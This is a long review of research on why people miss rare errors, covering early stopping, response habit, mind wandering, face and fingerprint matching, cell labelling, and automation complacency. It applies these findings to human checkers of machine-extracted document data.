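Eye-tracking gives the most direct evidence of early stopping. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Peltier and Becker in which 10 percent of displays contained a target. In 76 percent of misses, the person had never looked at the target, so being more willing to report targets would not have helped. Radiologists also miss targets this way, though less often. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, eye-tracking studies attribute more than a third of missed cancers to radiologists who never looked at the area around the tumour.

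Early stopping can't explain everything, though, because it should reduce measured sensitivity. A searcher might normally find 93 percent of targets and raise false alarms on 5 percent of displays without a target. If they begin stopping three-quarters of the way through each display, they will find about 70 percent of targets and raise false alarms on just under 4 percent of displays without one. Their d′ will fall from 3.1 to 2.3. A drop of that size, repeated across many experiments, should have shown up in the meta-analysis.

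The two-threshold model is also weaker when targets are common. It assumes that a person who stops searching without finding a target always answers "no". Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, question this assumption because researchers have found very high false-alarm rates at high prevalence. People who expect a target seem sometimes to answer "yes" without having found one. This weakness matters less for a checker who expects few errors.

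Tasks that people can't end early pose a more serious challenge. Becker and colleagues had volunteers watch 24 letter-like shapes drift across a screen for 24 minutes and press a key whenever they saw the target, which was a T for some people and an L for others. These volunteers couldn't say "no" and move on, so a stopping threshold for each display couldn't have cut their search short. Other volunteers searched still displays of the same shapes, each shown for six seconds regardless of what they pressed. Targets appeared in either 10 or 40 percent of the six-second periods, and nobody got feedback on their accuracy.

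If early stopping caused most of the effect, the effect should have been much smaller with moving shapes, but it was about the same size. Across both kinds of display, the 193 volunteers found 48.4 percent of common targets and 43.5 percent of rare ones. In a second experiment, people looked for two letters at once, one appearing 40 percent of the time and the other 10 percent. They found 41.4 percent of the common letters and 36.8 percent of the rare ones, again with no sign that movement made a difference.

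Becker and colleagues suggest an "activation threshold" at an earlier stage. People first get a rough impression of the whole scene, in which objects that stand out or resemble the target seem more promising, and then examine only the objects that seem promising enough. If rarity raises this threshold, people will examine fewer objects in both still and moving scenes. They would then stop earlier on still pictures because they have fewer objects to examine.

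The idea is plausible, but Becker and colleagues reach it mostly by ruling out other explanations. They did not track eye movements in these experiments, and they acknowledge that volunteers working at home could have "quit" by looking away from the screen. A stricter decision threshold for each object would also produce the effect with moving shapes. They doubt this is the whole explanation, mainly because of the earlier eye-tracking result, but that came from still displays. The effect was also small, about five percentage points, so a moderate difference between the still and moving displays would have been hard to detect.

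The two accounts predict different habits in checkers. A checker who stops early would tend to neglect the last fields on a long form, or give up looking for a value that is hard to find on the page. A checker with a higher activation threshold would neglect fields that look unremarkable, such as a plausible date in the right format, wherever they are on the form.

### Answering by habit

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, argued that when targets are rare, most of the extra misses in the laboratory happen because people see the target but press the wrong key. A person who has pressed "no" 60 times in a row may press it again and realise an instant too late that there was a target.

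Twenty young adults searched for a tool among photographs of toys, fruit and vegetables, clothing and birds. Tools appeared in 50, 10 or 2 percent of the displays, depending on the block, and the order of the blocks varied between people. Only ten of the participants could reverse their last answer, by pressing a key during the next display. No one received feedback.

| | 50% prevalence | 10% prevalence | 2% prevalence |
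|---|---|---|---|
| Missed, no correction possible | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Missed, before corrections counted | 8% | 19% | 27% |
| Missed, after corrections counted | 4% | 10% | 10% |

Of the corrections volunteers made with the correction key, 94.4 percent were for misses. Even people who could not correct their answers seemed to notice some of their mistakes. They answered faster than usual leading up to a miss and slowed by about 161 milliseconds just after one, although they were not told they were wrong.

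In Fleck and Mitroff's study, letting people correct themselves cut the rise in misses at low prevalence from 19 percentage points to 6. They concluded that prevalence has no effect on errors when people can make corrections, but their figures don't support so strong a claim. After corrections, the volunteers' miss rate was still two and a half times as high at 2 percent prevalence as at 50 percent. The difference was not statistically significant, but the group had only ten people, and each saw just 20 targets in the rarest condition.

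In 2009, Van Wert and colleagues replied with a harder task, in which volunteers searched simulated X-rays of baggage. The volunteers still often missed some rare targets, even though they could correct their answers. People can correct a miss only if they have seen the target, and in a cluttered bag they may never see it.

Rich, Kunar and colleagues (2008), in *Why do we miss rare targets?*, had already found a similar split with simple shapes. Making people wait before they could answer removed the effect when the target was easy to spot, but not when they had to inspect the shapes one by one. Habit therefore seems to explain misses in quick, easy searches much more than in slow, hard ones.

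In another experiment, Wolfe and colleagues gave "speeding tickets" to people who answered too fast, but they still missed many rare targets. Fleck and Mitroff objected that watching the clock is a second task, that people could have waited before starting to search, and that the delay may have been too short to break the habit. These objections are reasonable, so the experiment is weak evidence for or against the idea that people miss rare targets because they answer too fast.

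The misses on planted mammograms are harder to attribute to habit. Fleck and Mitroff point out that radiologists spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan and read fewer than 100 in a day, whereas their volunteers made 1,400 responses in about 80 minutes, each in under three seconds. They took this as a reason to expect no prevalence effect in radiology. Evans and colleagues found signs of one six years later, and hasty responses probably did not cause it.

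A checker who accepts prefilled values by repeatedly pressing the same key works more like the volunteers than the radiologists. People form this habit from their own repeated answers and don't need feedback to do so, which may be why Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers showed the full effect without any. But before every 200 displays, the volunteers also read whether tools would be common or rare, so expectation could have produced the effect instead.

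### Looking without recognising

People can also look straight at a rare target and miss it. Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe (2022), in *Normal blindness*, call these "looked but failed to see" errors and include typos that writers overlook in their own papers.

Hout, Walenchok and colleagues (2015), in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect*, tested in four experiments whether people still miss rare targets when neither early stopping nor habit can be responsible. Volunteers looked for a common and a rare kind of target at once. Because one kind or the other appeared often, they had no reason to stop early on every display and no long run of "no" answers to turn into a habit. In some of the experiments, images also flashed one after another at a fixed pace, so the volunteers could not end the sequence themselves. They still missed the rare kind more often than the common kind.

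Hout and colleagues also tracked eye movements in the ordinary search task. According to *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026), people in that study and a similar one by Godwin's group took longer to look at a rare target for the first time and longer to identify it once they had looked at it. They were also more likely to dismiss a rare target as harmless after looking directly at it.

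These results differ from the finding that people had never looked at the target in 76 percent of misses, but they don't contradict it. Much of the difference comes from how the experiments were designed. In the experiment by Peltier and Becker, targets of any kind were rare, so people had good reason to stop searching early. In the work by Hout and by Godwin, only one of the two kinds of target was rare, so most of the remaining difficulty was in finding and recognising that kind. In a real job, the mixture of causes will depend on whether all errors are rare or only some kinds.

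Document checkers may face both situations. In any single field, errors of all kinds are rare, as targets were for Peltier and Becker's volunteers. Across a whole page, only particular kinds of error are rare, which is closer to Hout's experiments.

At least two explanations could account for how people look at a target without recognising it. In the first, evidence about an object builds up over a fraction of a second, and people judge the object once the evidence reaches either a "target" limit or a "harmless" limit. When targets are rare, people start closer to the "harmless" limit. Peltier and Becker's eye-tracking data fit this account, because people spent less time on harmless objects and more time on targets when targets were rare. This account describes a stricter decision threshold as a process over time, so looking without recognising is partly the same as the first cause. In the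 second explanation, from Wolfe, Kosovicheva and Wolfe, people allow each object a limited time, which shrinks as targets become rarer. The time for some targets then runs out before the person recognises them.

Knowing what errors look like offers some protection against missing them. O'Donnell and Wyble (2022), in *The influence of category representativeness on the low prevalence effect*, first asked 44 students to list items banned from carry-on bags. Twenty-three listed knives, and none listed gas cans. Other volunteers then looked for banned items among four pictures at a time, with feedback after every display. Half of the displays contained a knife or a gas can. Nine in ten of these targets were knives for some volunteers and gas cans for the rest.

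Volunteers found 94.7 percent of the knives and 87.8 percent of the gas cans when those items were the common target. When the items were the rare target, volunteers found 83.8 percent of the knives but only 44.8 percent of the gas cans. All of them had seen pictures of both items before they started. O'Donnell and Wyble got the same pattern with water bottles, which students often named, and fireworks, which they seldom named.

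The displays had only four separate pictures, so early stopping is unlikely to explain the misses. O'Donnell and Wyble think that people give priority to the targets that come to mind first, and that finding any target renews this priority for the typical ones. A rare target that few people think of would then get little priority at the start, and finding other targets would do little to raise it.

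Similarly, someone who thinks of extraction errors as garbled digits may keep catching garbled digits when they become rare, but miss a due date in the invoice-date field. The analogy is limited because gas cans may also be harder to recognise than knives, but the gap between the two was only seven points when they were common, compared with 39 when they were rare.

### Fatigue and wandering minds

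All four causes differ from the vigilance decrement, the decline in performance during long periods of monitoring. The low-prevalence effect can be strong in the first ten minutes of work, and people who have worked for hours can miss more targets even when targets are common.

The experiment in which prevalence rose and fell in a wave most clearly distinguishes the prevalence effect from fatigue. Fatigue builds up during a session, so if it were responsible, people should have become steadily worse. Instead, their threshold went back down whenever targets became common again. Fleck and Mitroff varied the order of their blocks and also found no systematic effect of order.

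Early vigilance research also found a low-prevalence effect. As Becker and colleagues recount, Colquhoun and Baddeley showed people a series of circle arrays in the 1960s and asked them to respond when one circle was slightly larger than the rest. People missed more of the large circles when these were rare because their threshold for responding rose, with no change in sensitivity. In practice, this effect is easy to confuse with a decline in vigilance over time. A new checker may start work expecting many errors, then require stronger evidence before flagging one as few turn up over the first days. A manager would see detection fall and might attribute it to tiredness, when the checker has only learned how rare errors are.

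A lapse of attention also matters less in checking a payslip than in watching a typical vigilance display, because the payslip stays on the screen until the checker moves on. In most vigilance experiments the signal disappeared after a second or so, and anyone who looked away at that moment missed it.

Dewis and colleagues argue that inattention causes much of the low-prevalence effect. In their experiment, 60 people searched 1,420 displays for a T of a particular colour among Ls. The T appeared in 10 percent of displays for some people and 50 percent for others. After one in four displays, people reported whether they had just been thinking about the search or something else. They weren't told whether their search answers were right, so that they wouldn't blame known mistakes on daydreaming.

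People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and this effect was larger when targets were rare. On displays with a target, people who rarely saw targets were also more likely to report mind wandering. When Dewis and colleagues compared statistical models of the misses, the best one included mind wandering but not prevalence. By one measure, it had eight to ten times as much support from the data as models that included both.

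Taken literally, that model would mean that prevalence has no effect, which contradicts the experiment's finding that people missed rare targets more often. Dewis and colleagues accept this and draw the milder conclusion that rarity makes people's minds wander, which leads them to miss targets, and that rarity also causes some misses directly.

There are three reasons to treat even the milder version with caution. First, people reported on their attention after answering. Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers often knew they had made a mistake without being told, and people who know they have just missed a target may be more willing to say they were daydreaming. Second, people whose minds were wandering were slower to say "no", but rarity makes people say "no" faster, so mind wandering can't account for the most familiar sign of early stopping. Third, each person in the group with rare targets answered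 the question about attention after only about 35 displays that contained a target.

Still, inattention explains some facts that the other causes don't explain well. It doesn't depend on feedback, and it could build up in any long, uneventful task. If it is a major cause, it would apply to checkers more directly than early stopping does, because a distracted checker can look at both numbers without registering either.

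### When rarity makes people report more

The causes described so far all make people more likely to miss rare targets, but rarity can also make people more likely to report one. Levari and colleagues (2018) had people sort ambiguous items without feedback, judging for example whether a dot was blue or a proposal was unethical. As members of the category became rarer, people widened the category. Levari and colleagues call this prevalence-induced concept change. In signal detection terms, people lowered their decision threshold, so they needed less evidence to say that an item belonged.

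The direction in which the threshold moves seems to depend on feedback. According to Caruso and colleagues, Lyu's group repeated this kind of task in 2021 and found that people widened the category when they got no feedback and narrowed it when they did. One explanation is that people who keep saying "no" without confirmation start to doubt their idea of what a target is, or suspect that they are missing some. Being told that each "no" is correct would prevent these doubts.

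In a conference presentation, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, Cox (2026) looked for both effects in a visual search. Volunteers searched for a T among Ls in two blocks. The T was present in 80 percent of displays in one block and 20 percent in the other. The 106 people who got feedback missed more targets when targets were rare, and gave up sooner on displays without one. The 98 people who got no feedback missed about as many targets in both blocks and took about as long, but raised more false alarms when targets were rare.

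This goes a little further than most other search experiments without feedback. But a 20 percent rate is far from rare by the standards of extracted data, and the presentation is only an abstract, so it is too early to say how often searchers widen their idea of a target.

Document checkers can widen their idea of a mistake more easily for names, addresses and descriptions than for exact fields such as account numbers, which either match the page or do not. A checker who sees few real mistakes might begin to flag "J. Smith" where the page has "John Smith", or "Ltd" for "Limited", after letting both pass in the first week. The organisation would see more corrections and might conclude that checking had become more careful, even though checkers were still missing wrong account numbers at the same rate.

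## Whether checking a field against its source is the same kind of task

Someone searching a suitcase for a knife doesn't know whether there is one or where it would be, but a person checking the pay date on a payslip knows which value to look at and, if the software has marked the right spot, where to find it. They then only have to decide whether the extracted date matches the one on the payslip. Psychologists call this a matching task. Several groups have measured how well people do it when mismatches are rare, though mostly with faces and fingerprints rather than typed values.

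### Searching and comparing

| Feature | Searching a picture | Checking a field |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a target | A familiar kind of object, such as a tool or a tumour | Any disagreement between the form and the page |
| Where it can be | Anywhere in the picture | In one box on the form; on the page, at a marked spot or wherever the checker finds it |
| Judgements per screen | Usually one | Up to 40, or one for the whole document |
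| Pace | The person decides, in most experiments | The checker decides, often with an hourly quota |
| Feedback | After each answer, in most experiments | Seldom, and late |
| Cost of a miss | None in the laboratory, possibly a life in a clinic | From nothing to a payment into a stranger's account |

Early stopping changes the most when the checker already knows where to look. A person who stops searching a picture early has still looked at part of it, but a checker who stops early may not have looked at the source at all. For example, a checker may see a date on the form in the right format and the right month and accept it without turning to the payslip.

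Suppose a checker consults the page for 95 percent of fields and misses 2 percent of the wrong values there. For the other fields, the checker judges by plausibility and catches only the quarter of wrong values that look odd. Overall, this checker misses about 6 percent of wrong values. If a long run of correct values leads the same person to consult the page for only 70 percent of fields, the miss rate rises to about 24 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how a task could have a large low-prevalence effect even if nothing in it is hard to see.

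A checker can also look for the wrong thing. Someone who reads "14 March" in the invoice-date box may scan the invoice for "14 March", find it and move on, although it is the due date. More patience would not have helped, because the search succeeded. To catch this error, the checker has to find the invoice date on the page before reading the form. Looking for rows that the software dropped is still a visual search, because the checker has to go through the page line by line.

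How habitual the checker's response becomes depends on the form. If the checker must press a key to confirm each of 40 values, the run of identical answers is longer than in most experiments. Many forms instead let the checker leave correct values alone and press one key to submit the document. At 99 percent accuracy, about a third of 40-field documents need a correction, so pressing that key doesn't become as automatic. However, the checker then accepts most fields without a keystroke that could prompt a second thought.

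How a person judges one field may also depend on the other fields on the screen. Trinh, Dunn and White (2022), in *Verifying unfamiliar identities*, found that people were more likely to judge two photographs to be of the same person after seeing matching names, even when the names had no bearing on the faces. By analogy, a checker might be more likely to accept a wrong account number shown with a correct name and address than one shown alone, and nearly every wrong value in extracted data appears alongside correct ones.

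Checkers get little feedback, which should weaken the effect, but the feedback they do get is one-sided. Weatherford, Erickson and colleagues (2020), in *You shall not pass*, point out that a screener who wrongly rejects a genuine identity card soon finds out, because its owner produces another document, but one who accepts a fake will probably never know. Similarly, a checker who doubts a correct value goes back to the page, finds the same value and learns at once that the doubt was a waste of time, which teaches the checker to doubt less.

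### Faces and identity cards

The matching task that psychologists have studied most closely under low prevalence is the one a border officer does. Papesh and Goldinger (2014), in *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, showed people a face beside an identity card and asked whether both belonged to the same person. Half of the pairs were mismatches for some people, and a tenth were for others. In Scientific American's *How Hard Is It to Catch a Fake Passport?*, Papesh recounts that people missed 45 percent of mismatches when these were rare. Later papers differ slightly on the miss rate when mismatches were common. *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* gives an increase from 20 to 45 percent, while Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, give one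 from 25 to nearly 50 percent. In both accounts, rarity added 20 to 25 points, at least as much as it did in the search for tools.

People in that study did not have to search a cluttered display or hurry. Papesh and Goldinger asked them how certain they were and gave them a second chance to view some pairs, but the misses persisted. In Fleck and Mitroff's tool search, by contrast, a chance to correct the last answer removed most of the extra misses. Pressing the wrong key therefore explains few of the misses with faces. People also answered faster when they wrongly accepted a mismatch. Weatherford and colleagues take this as a sign that people stopped comparing too soon or attended only to the features that matched. A checker who confirms only the first and last digits of an account number would be doing much the same.

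The study warned people after each mistake. Papesh, Heisick and Warner (2018), in *The persistent low-prevalence effect in unfamiliar face-matching*, tested whether such feedback mattered and found that rarity affected people only if they got feedback on individual answers. In a second experiment, rarity shifted the decision threshold but did not change sensitivity, as in most search tasks.

In their other three experiments, they tried to undo the shift. People judged four sets of 50 pairs, with a short block full of mismatches halfway through. By the second set, those who rarely saw mismatches had already become reluctant to report them. Only one version of the extra block, which had 18 pairs, made people slightly more willing to report mismatches in the third set, and the reluctance returned by the fourth. This suggests that a morning of practice on bad documents may not keep checkers alert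 all week.

Weatherford and colleagues varied both the photographs and the feedback. In the first of three experiments, 91 students judged 140 pairs of photographs taken on the same day with different cameras. Mismatches made up 80, 50 or 20 percent of the pairs, and a delay of a few seconds followed each mistake. The students became less willing to report a mismatch as mismatches became rarer, but their sensitivity (d′) hardly changed. The other two experiments each used 100 pairs, of which 90, 50 or 10 percent were mismatches, and the photographs were taken at least six months or at least a year apart. Students got feedback on every answer, on mistakes only, or not at all.

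With either kind of feedback, students were less accurate on whichever kind of pair was rare. Without feedback, prevalence made no reliable difference to their accuracy. In the third experiment, however, where one photograph was a selfie at least a year older than the other, students' decision threshold moved with prevalence even when they got no feedback. That result matters for document checking because these photographs were the hardest and most realistic. But each experiment split about 84 students into nine groups of about nine people, and each student in the rare-mismatch groups saw only ten mismatches. With groups that small, a moderate effect could easily be missed or exaggerated.

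When the photographs were taken further apart in time, the rarity of mismatches also reduced sensitivity. The meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues did not find this reduction in visual search. A real fall in sensitivity would be worse than a stricter threshold, because rewards or instructions that make people readier to object cannot fully correct it. Sensitivity may fall because matching two variable images takes effort, and people who expect a match put in less.

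Several studies did not find a low-prevalence effect. Weatherford and colleagues describe an experiment by Bindemann and two colleagues in which people judged 49 pairs, with either 24 mismatches or none, and then one critical mismatch. Those who had seen no mismatches were no more likely to miss it. Weatherford and colleagues object that the critical pair looked much more alike than the earlier mismatches, so people who had seen those had learned to expect obvious ones. The objection is fair, and the experiment also gave no feedback after each answer. *Low prevalence match and mismatch detection in simultaneous face matching* reports that 452 people of ordinary ability were more accurate at low prevalence, which surprised the researchers.

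The thesis *An analysis of face matching accuracy and related variables* combined earlier studies and found that the share of mismatches had no significant effect overall. In its follow-up experiment, telling people the share made the low-prevalence effect smaller. This second result counts against the idea that knowing the software is 99 percent accurate makes a checker miss more errors.

Experience seems to help little. Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, found that security professionals did no better than other people at detecting rare fake IDs.

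### Fingerprints and phishing emails

Fingerprint comparison is a useful parallel to field checking because either answer can be the rare one. Growns and Kukucka (2021), in *The prevalence effect in fingerprint identification*, had 287 people judge 100 pairs of prints and varied the share of pairs that came from the same finger. That share affected both misses (failing to see that two prints matched) and false alarms (declaring a match between prints from different people).

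A document checker who misses an error has called two different things the same, which in fingerprint comparison is a false alarm. Dunn, Helm and colleagues (2022), in *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, report that both forensic trainees and complete novices make this error more often when most pairs match. In Prolific's *What does the low prevalence effect mean for forensic science*, one of the researchers says that trained examiners are far more accurate than novices. That accuracy would help with clear cases, but people can be accurate in general and still have a threshold that shifts, as radiologists do.

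Spotting a phishing email is closer to checking a field without the source than to comparing the two, because the reader has no original and must decide whether the email seems right. In *Hacking The Human*, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) had people do simulated clerical work with 300 emails containing personal information, of which 1, 5 or 20 percent were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at 1 percent, and accuracy fell along a logarithmic curve as attacks became rarer, the same shape that Mitroff and Biggs found in their phone game. Sawyer and Hancock call this a "prevalence paradox", in which the more attacks an automatic filter removes, the more likely a person is to fall for those that remain. The same argument applies directly to extraction software whose accuracy improves from 98 to 99.5 percent.

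The evidence for a logarithmic curve is thin, though, and weaker than the evidence for the direction of the effect. According to the security company Kaspersky, the study had 33 participants, all students. At 1 percent, each person saw three attacks in 300 emails, so if the three groups were equal in size, the results for that condition rest on 33 attacks. Three prevalence levels are also too few to tell a logarithmic curve from many others.

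### Paid labellers and rare cells

The largest recent test in a working operation comes from data labelling, in which people classify items so that a company can train a model on the answers. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied people who judged whether white blood cells in images were blasts, meaning cancerous cells. Each image showed one cell, so the labellers had nothing to search for and could only err by misjudging the cell, just as a checker with one value in front of them can only misjudge that value.

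Epping and colleagues first reanalysed data that Trueblood's group published in 2021. In one experiment, 57 students classified cells in 14 blocks of 80. After two blocks in which half of the cells were blasts, some students moved to blocks with 10 percent blasts and others to blocks with 90 percent. Before each block, they read what share of the cells would be blasts. They got feedback during practice but not afterwards. At 10 percent, the average student missed 51.1 percent of the blasts. Another 39 students, who worked at 25, 50 and 75 percent, also missed more blasts as blasts became rarer.

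This counts against the view that the effect needs feedback. However, Caruso and colleagues cite a separate experiment with the same kind of cell, in which rarity without feedback did not shift the thresholds of novices or experts. The results may differ because Trueblood's students knew the exact proportion in advance and did not need to learn it from feedback. But the thesis on face matching found that knowing the rate reduced the effect, and this conflict is unresolved. It matters to employers because a checker usually knows roughly how accurate the software is.

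Epping and colleagues then tested whether several labellers could make up for one another's mistakes. For each image, they randomly drew seven students' answers and took the majority verdict, repeating the draw 100 times. Pooling reduced both kinds of error in nearly every condition, but it made misses more common in the 10 percent condition.

If each person is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*). The majority is therefore more accurate than one person when *p* is above one half and less accurate when it is below. If each person misses 25 percent of wrong values, the majority misses about 16 percent, but if each misses 60 percent, the majority misses about 65 percent. Real labellers do somewhat worse than the formula predicts when they find the same items difficult.

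Majority voting causes the harm here. In most offices, one checker's objection is enough to send a value for a second look. Under that rule, an extra checker can only reduce misses, though false alarms increase. The finding is a concern for organisations that settle disagreements by vote.

The field experiment ran on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete to label medical images for small prizes, with $30 for first place in each contest. Two of the six researchers have ties to Centaur Labs, the company behind the platform. The experiment included 290 people who each judged at least 200 cells. A third of the cells had known answers, and labellers got feedback on those and were ranked on them. The other two thirds represented the real work and came without feedback, and blasts always made up 20 percent of them.

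Epping and colleagues varied the share of blasts among the cells with feedback (20 or 50 percent) and the way people answered (yes or no, or a slider for the probability that the cell was a blast). The experiment shows how far an employer can shift people's judgement of rare items by changing the mix of items that get feedback. It can't show how misses grow with rarity, because the share of blasts in the real work never changed.

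When 20 percent of the feedback cells were blasts, as in the real work, individual labellers missed 35 to 40 percent of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10 to 15 percent of the other cells. When half of the feedback cells were blasts, misses fell and false alarms rose, which brought the two rates much closer. Part of this change may be due to higher overall prevalence, because blasts also rose from 20 to 30 percent of all the cells a labeller saw.

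At the prevalence that document checkers face, equal miss and false-alarm rates would produce far more needless corrections than missed errors. In the example of 40,000 values with 400 errors, lowering the miss rate by one percentage point catches four more errors, while raising the false-alarm rate by one point adds 396 needless corrections.

The researchers also tried to repair the answers afterwards. Using the cells with known answers, they fitted a formula that converts a stated probability *p* into a corrected one, *f*:

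ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)) = *α* ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) + *β*

*β* shifts all the estimates up or down, and *α* spreads them out or squeezes them together. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 1, an estimate of 0.35 becomes 0.59, so a cell narrowly labelled healthy is relabelled as a blast. Epping and colleagues corrected each labeller's estimates, then averaged the estimates of nine labellers, and in some versions corrected the average too. The results below are for feedback with 20 percent blasts.

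| Answers used | Blasts missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller, yes/no or slider | 35–40% | 10–15% |
| One labeller, slider, corrected individually | about 60% | about 3% |
| Nine labellers pooled, yes/no | 28% | under 3% |
| Nine pooled, corrected individually | about 55% | under 3% |
| Nine pooled, corrected individually and as a group | about 9% | about 3% |

Correcting each labeller separately made misses far more common. Correcting the group average fixed this, because the average was wrong in a consistent way. Roughly three quarters of the cells that the group rated between about 29 and 43 percent likely to be blasts were blasts, so people had the evidence but understated it. Averaging slider answers without correction also produced fewer misses than pooling yes/no answers, since an answer of 40 percent gives more information than a no.

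Models trained on these labels mostly inherited the pattern. Those trained on the pooled yes/no answers missed 24 percent of blasts, slightly fewer than the labels did.

The remedy would be hard to copy for extracted data. It needs nine people per item, a probability from each, and enough known errors to fit the formula. The cells with known answers included 116 blasts. If 1 percent of fields are wrong, an organisation would have to establish the correct answer for about 11,600 fields to collect 116 wrong values. The finding that people sometimes half-notice a rare target and then say no applies more easily. A form with an "unsure" button might record some of those doubts, although Epping and colleagues did not test one.

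### Copied numbers, poor scans and fields that need a rule

In several tasks where people know the location and have nothing to search through, they still miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so a known location doesn't protect a checker by itself. But these tasks are much harder than most field checks. In the easiest of the face experiments, students were right about 89 percent of the matching pairs and 82 percent of the mismatches on average, which implies a sensitivity of about 2.1. The cell labellers' error rates imply a sensitivity of about 1.5. At sensitivities this low, a shift in the threshold causes many misses.

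In clear print the threshold hardly matters, because anyone who compares 4471 with 4417 digit by digit will see the difference. For fields that are copied or compared exactly, the face and cell experiments therefore provide little evidence about what happens after the checker has read both values properly. Errors are more likely to be missed earlier, when the checker accepts a plausible number without comparing it with the source or reads only part of it. The phishing study is the nearest evidence on judging by plausibility, and it suggests that people do this less well when the targets are rare. It doesn't measure how often people skip the comparison, which we would need to know to determine how large the effect is for copied numbers.

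When a scan is poor or the source is handwritten, checking a field is about as difficult as the tasks in the experiments. A checker who can't make out a digit, like someone comparing a face with an old photograph, will tend to accept the value on the form. For these fields, it is reasonable to expect the miss rate to rise by about 20 percentage points if the checker gets feedback or has a firm idea of how rare errors are.

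Fields that require a rule are different, because a checker who sees both the value and the source clearly may still have to decide whether a bonus counts as regular income, for example, or which of two addresses is the applicant's main one. These are category judgements. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) found that the low-prevalence effect can reverse in such judgements when people get no feedback. Caruso and colleagues describe a similar but weaker result for skin lesions, which people also judge one at a time. A checker without feedback might therefore start rejecting acceptable answers to the bonus question.

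## What changes when the value comes from a machine that is usually right

The students who compared faces and the labellers who judged blood cells started without a suggested answer. On a payslip, the form already shows 3,214.50 as the gross pay, and the checker knows that the software is nearly always right. This is a second pressure on the checker, besides the rarity of errors, and it could cause misses even if wrong values were common.

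### An answer already on the screen

The rarity of errors affects whether a checker expects to find one, but a prefilled value also affects what the checker expects to read. A checker who has just read 3,214.50 on the form may misread the 7 in a blurred 3,274.50 on the page as a 1. This can happen with the first payslip, before the checker has learned anything about how often the software is wrong.

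It often makes sense to give weight to the software's answer. Suppose the software gets 99 percent of fields right, a checker who reads the page once gets 97 percent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. The software is wrong and the checker right in 0.97 percent of fields (0.01 × 0.97), while the software is right and the checker wrong in 2.97 percent (0.99 × 0.03). When the two disagree, the software is therefore right about three times in four, so deferring to it is usually correct.

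If the software were 90 percent accurate, the same checker would be right in 78 percent of disagreements. As software becomes more accurate, the checker is right in a smaller share of disagreements, and so has good reason to doubt their own reading.

When a checker disagrees with the software, rereading the page makes the checker's answer more reliable. If the second reading matches the first, the checker is right about 91 percent of the time, even against software that is 99 percent accurate, because a careless slip seldom repeats itself. Rereading helps less on a smudged scan, since the checker will probably misread it the same way.

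In this calculation, the software's accuracy determines both how rare errors are and how much an ideal checker relies on the software. If the software is right 99 percent of the time, 1 percent of values are wrong, and an ideal checker needs no other information. In real people, reliance and the effect of rarity can occur separately. The labellers studied by Epping and colleagues missed rare cells without seeing a machine's answer, and people can also follow a machine that is often wrong.

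Automation complacency and automation bias are both responses to this second pressure, and they overlap. A checker who never looks at the payslip is complacent, while one who correctly reads 3,274.50 on it but decides that the software must be right shows something closer to automation bias. Both let the wrong value through, but making the payslip easier to read would help only the second checker.

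Macnamara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Partner in Meta-Analysis*, warns that even if an AI only highlights a passage, readers may prioritize that passage over unmarked text. Marking where the software found each value has this drawback for document checkers, because a mark in the wrong place leads them to the wrong value.

### Watching machines that hardly ever fail

Researchers first measured complacency in people who supervised automatic systems, often in simulated cockpits. In 1993 Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave volunteers several tasks at once while an automatic system dealt with faults on the engine gauges. The volunteers had to step in whenever the system missed a fault. They caught far fewer of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant than when it varied between high and low. Volunteers whose only task was to watch the gauges did well.

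In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman tested a system that failed only once in a session, and found that people with demanding work were more likely to miss the failure if it came late. In 2007 Bailey and Scerbo studied highly reliable systems and again found that people monitored the more reliable ones less well.

These volunteers had other work to attend to, and that seems to have mattered a great deal. Document checkers also have a competing task, the next document in the queue. A checker with an hourly quota gains time for it by trusting the software, much as the volunteers did for their other work.

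### Checkers who could see the first answer

Survey organisations had a version of this problem long before they used AI. When people describe their jobs or illnesses in their own words, a coder assigns each description a number from a standard list, and a second person checks the coding. Survey methodologists call the check independent verification if the second person codes the description without seeing the first coder's choice, and dependent verification if they can see it. Reviewing prefilled values is dependent verification with a machine as the first coder.

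Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues (2012), in *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations*, report that checking coders in their own experiments missed at least half of the errors. In a related job, fieldworkers received a list of the housing units in an area and had to add any that were missing. They added only 81 percent of the missing units. A checker looking for a row that the software dropped has the same task.

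*Cognitive aspects of dependent verification* gives four explanations for why checkers tend to accept the values they are shown. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) later adapted them to AI. People try to save effort, they use rules of thumb instead of examining each case, and they go along with sources that they like or think competent. They also expect a system to follow some logic, so they take an odd value to be the result of a rule they don't know about. This last explanation fits extraction well. A checker who sees an unexpected figure for taxable pay may assume that the software has applied some adjustment, when it has read the wrong line.

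*A Methodological Study of Quality Control Procedures for Mortality Medical Coding* (Harris and French, 1980) examines a job in which errors were about as rare as they are in good machine-extracted data. The US National Center for Health Statistics employed about 26 coders to turn the causes of death on death certificates into numerical codes. Harris and French took a tenth of the certificates from each of 30 batches, had several people check the same work in different ways, and compared the original coders' error rates as measured by each method.

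| Who checked | What they could see | Error rate they found |
|---|---|---|
| An expert, adjusted for the expert's own mistakes | Only the certificate | 4.27% |
| Three coders, with the majority taken as correct | Only the certificate | 3.75% |
| A strong coder | The original coder's answers | 3.67% |
| An expert | The original coder's answers and one other coder's | 3.05% |

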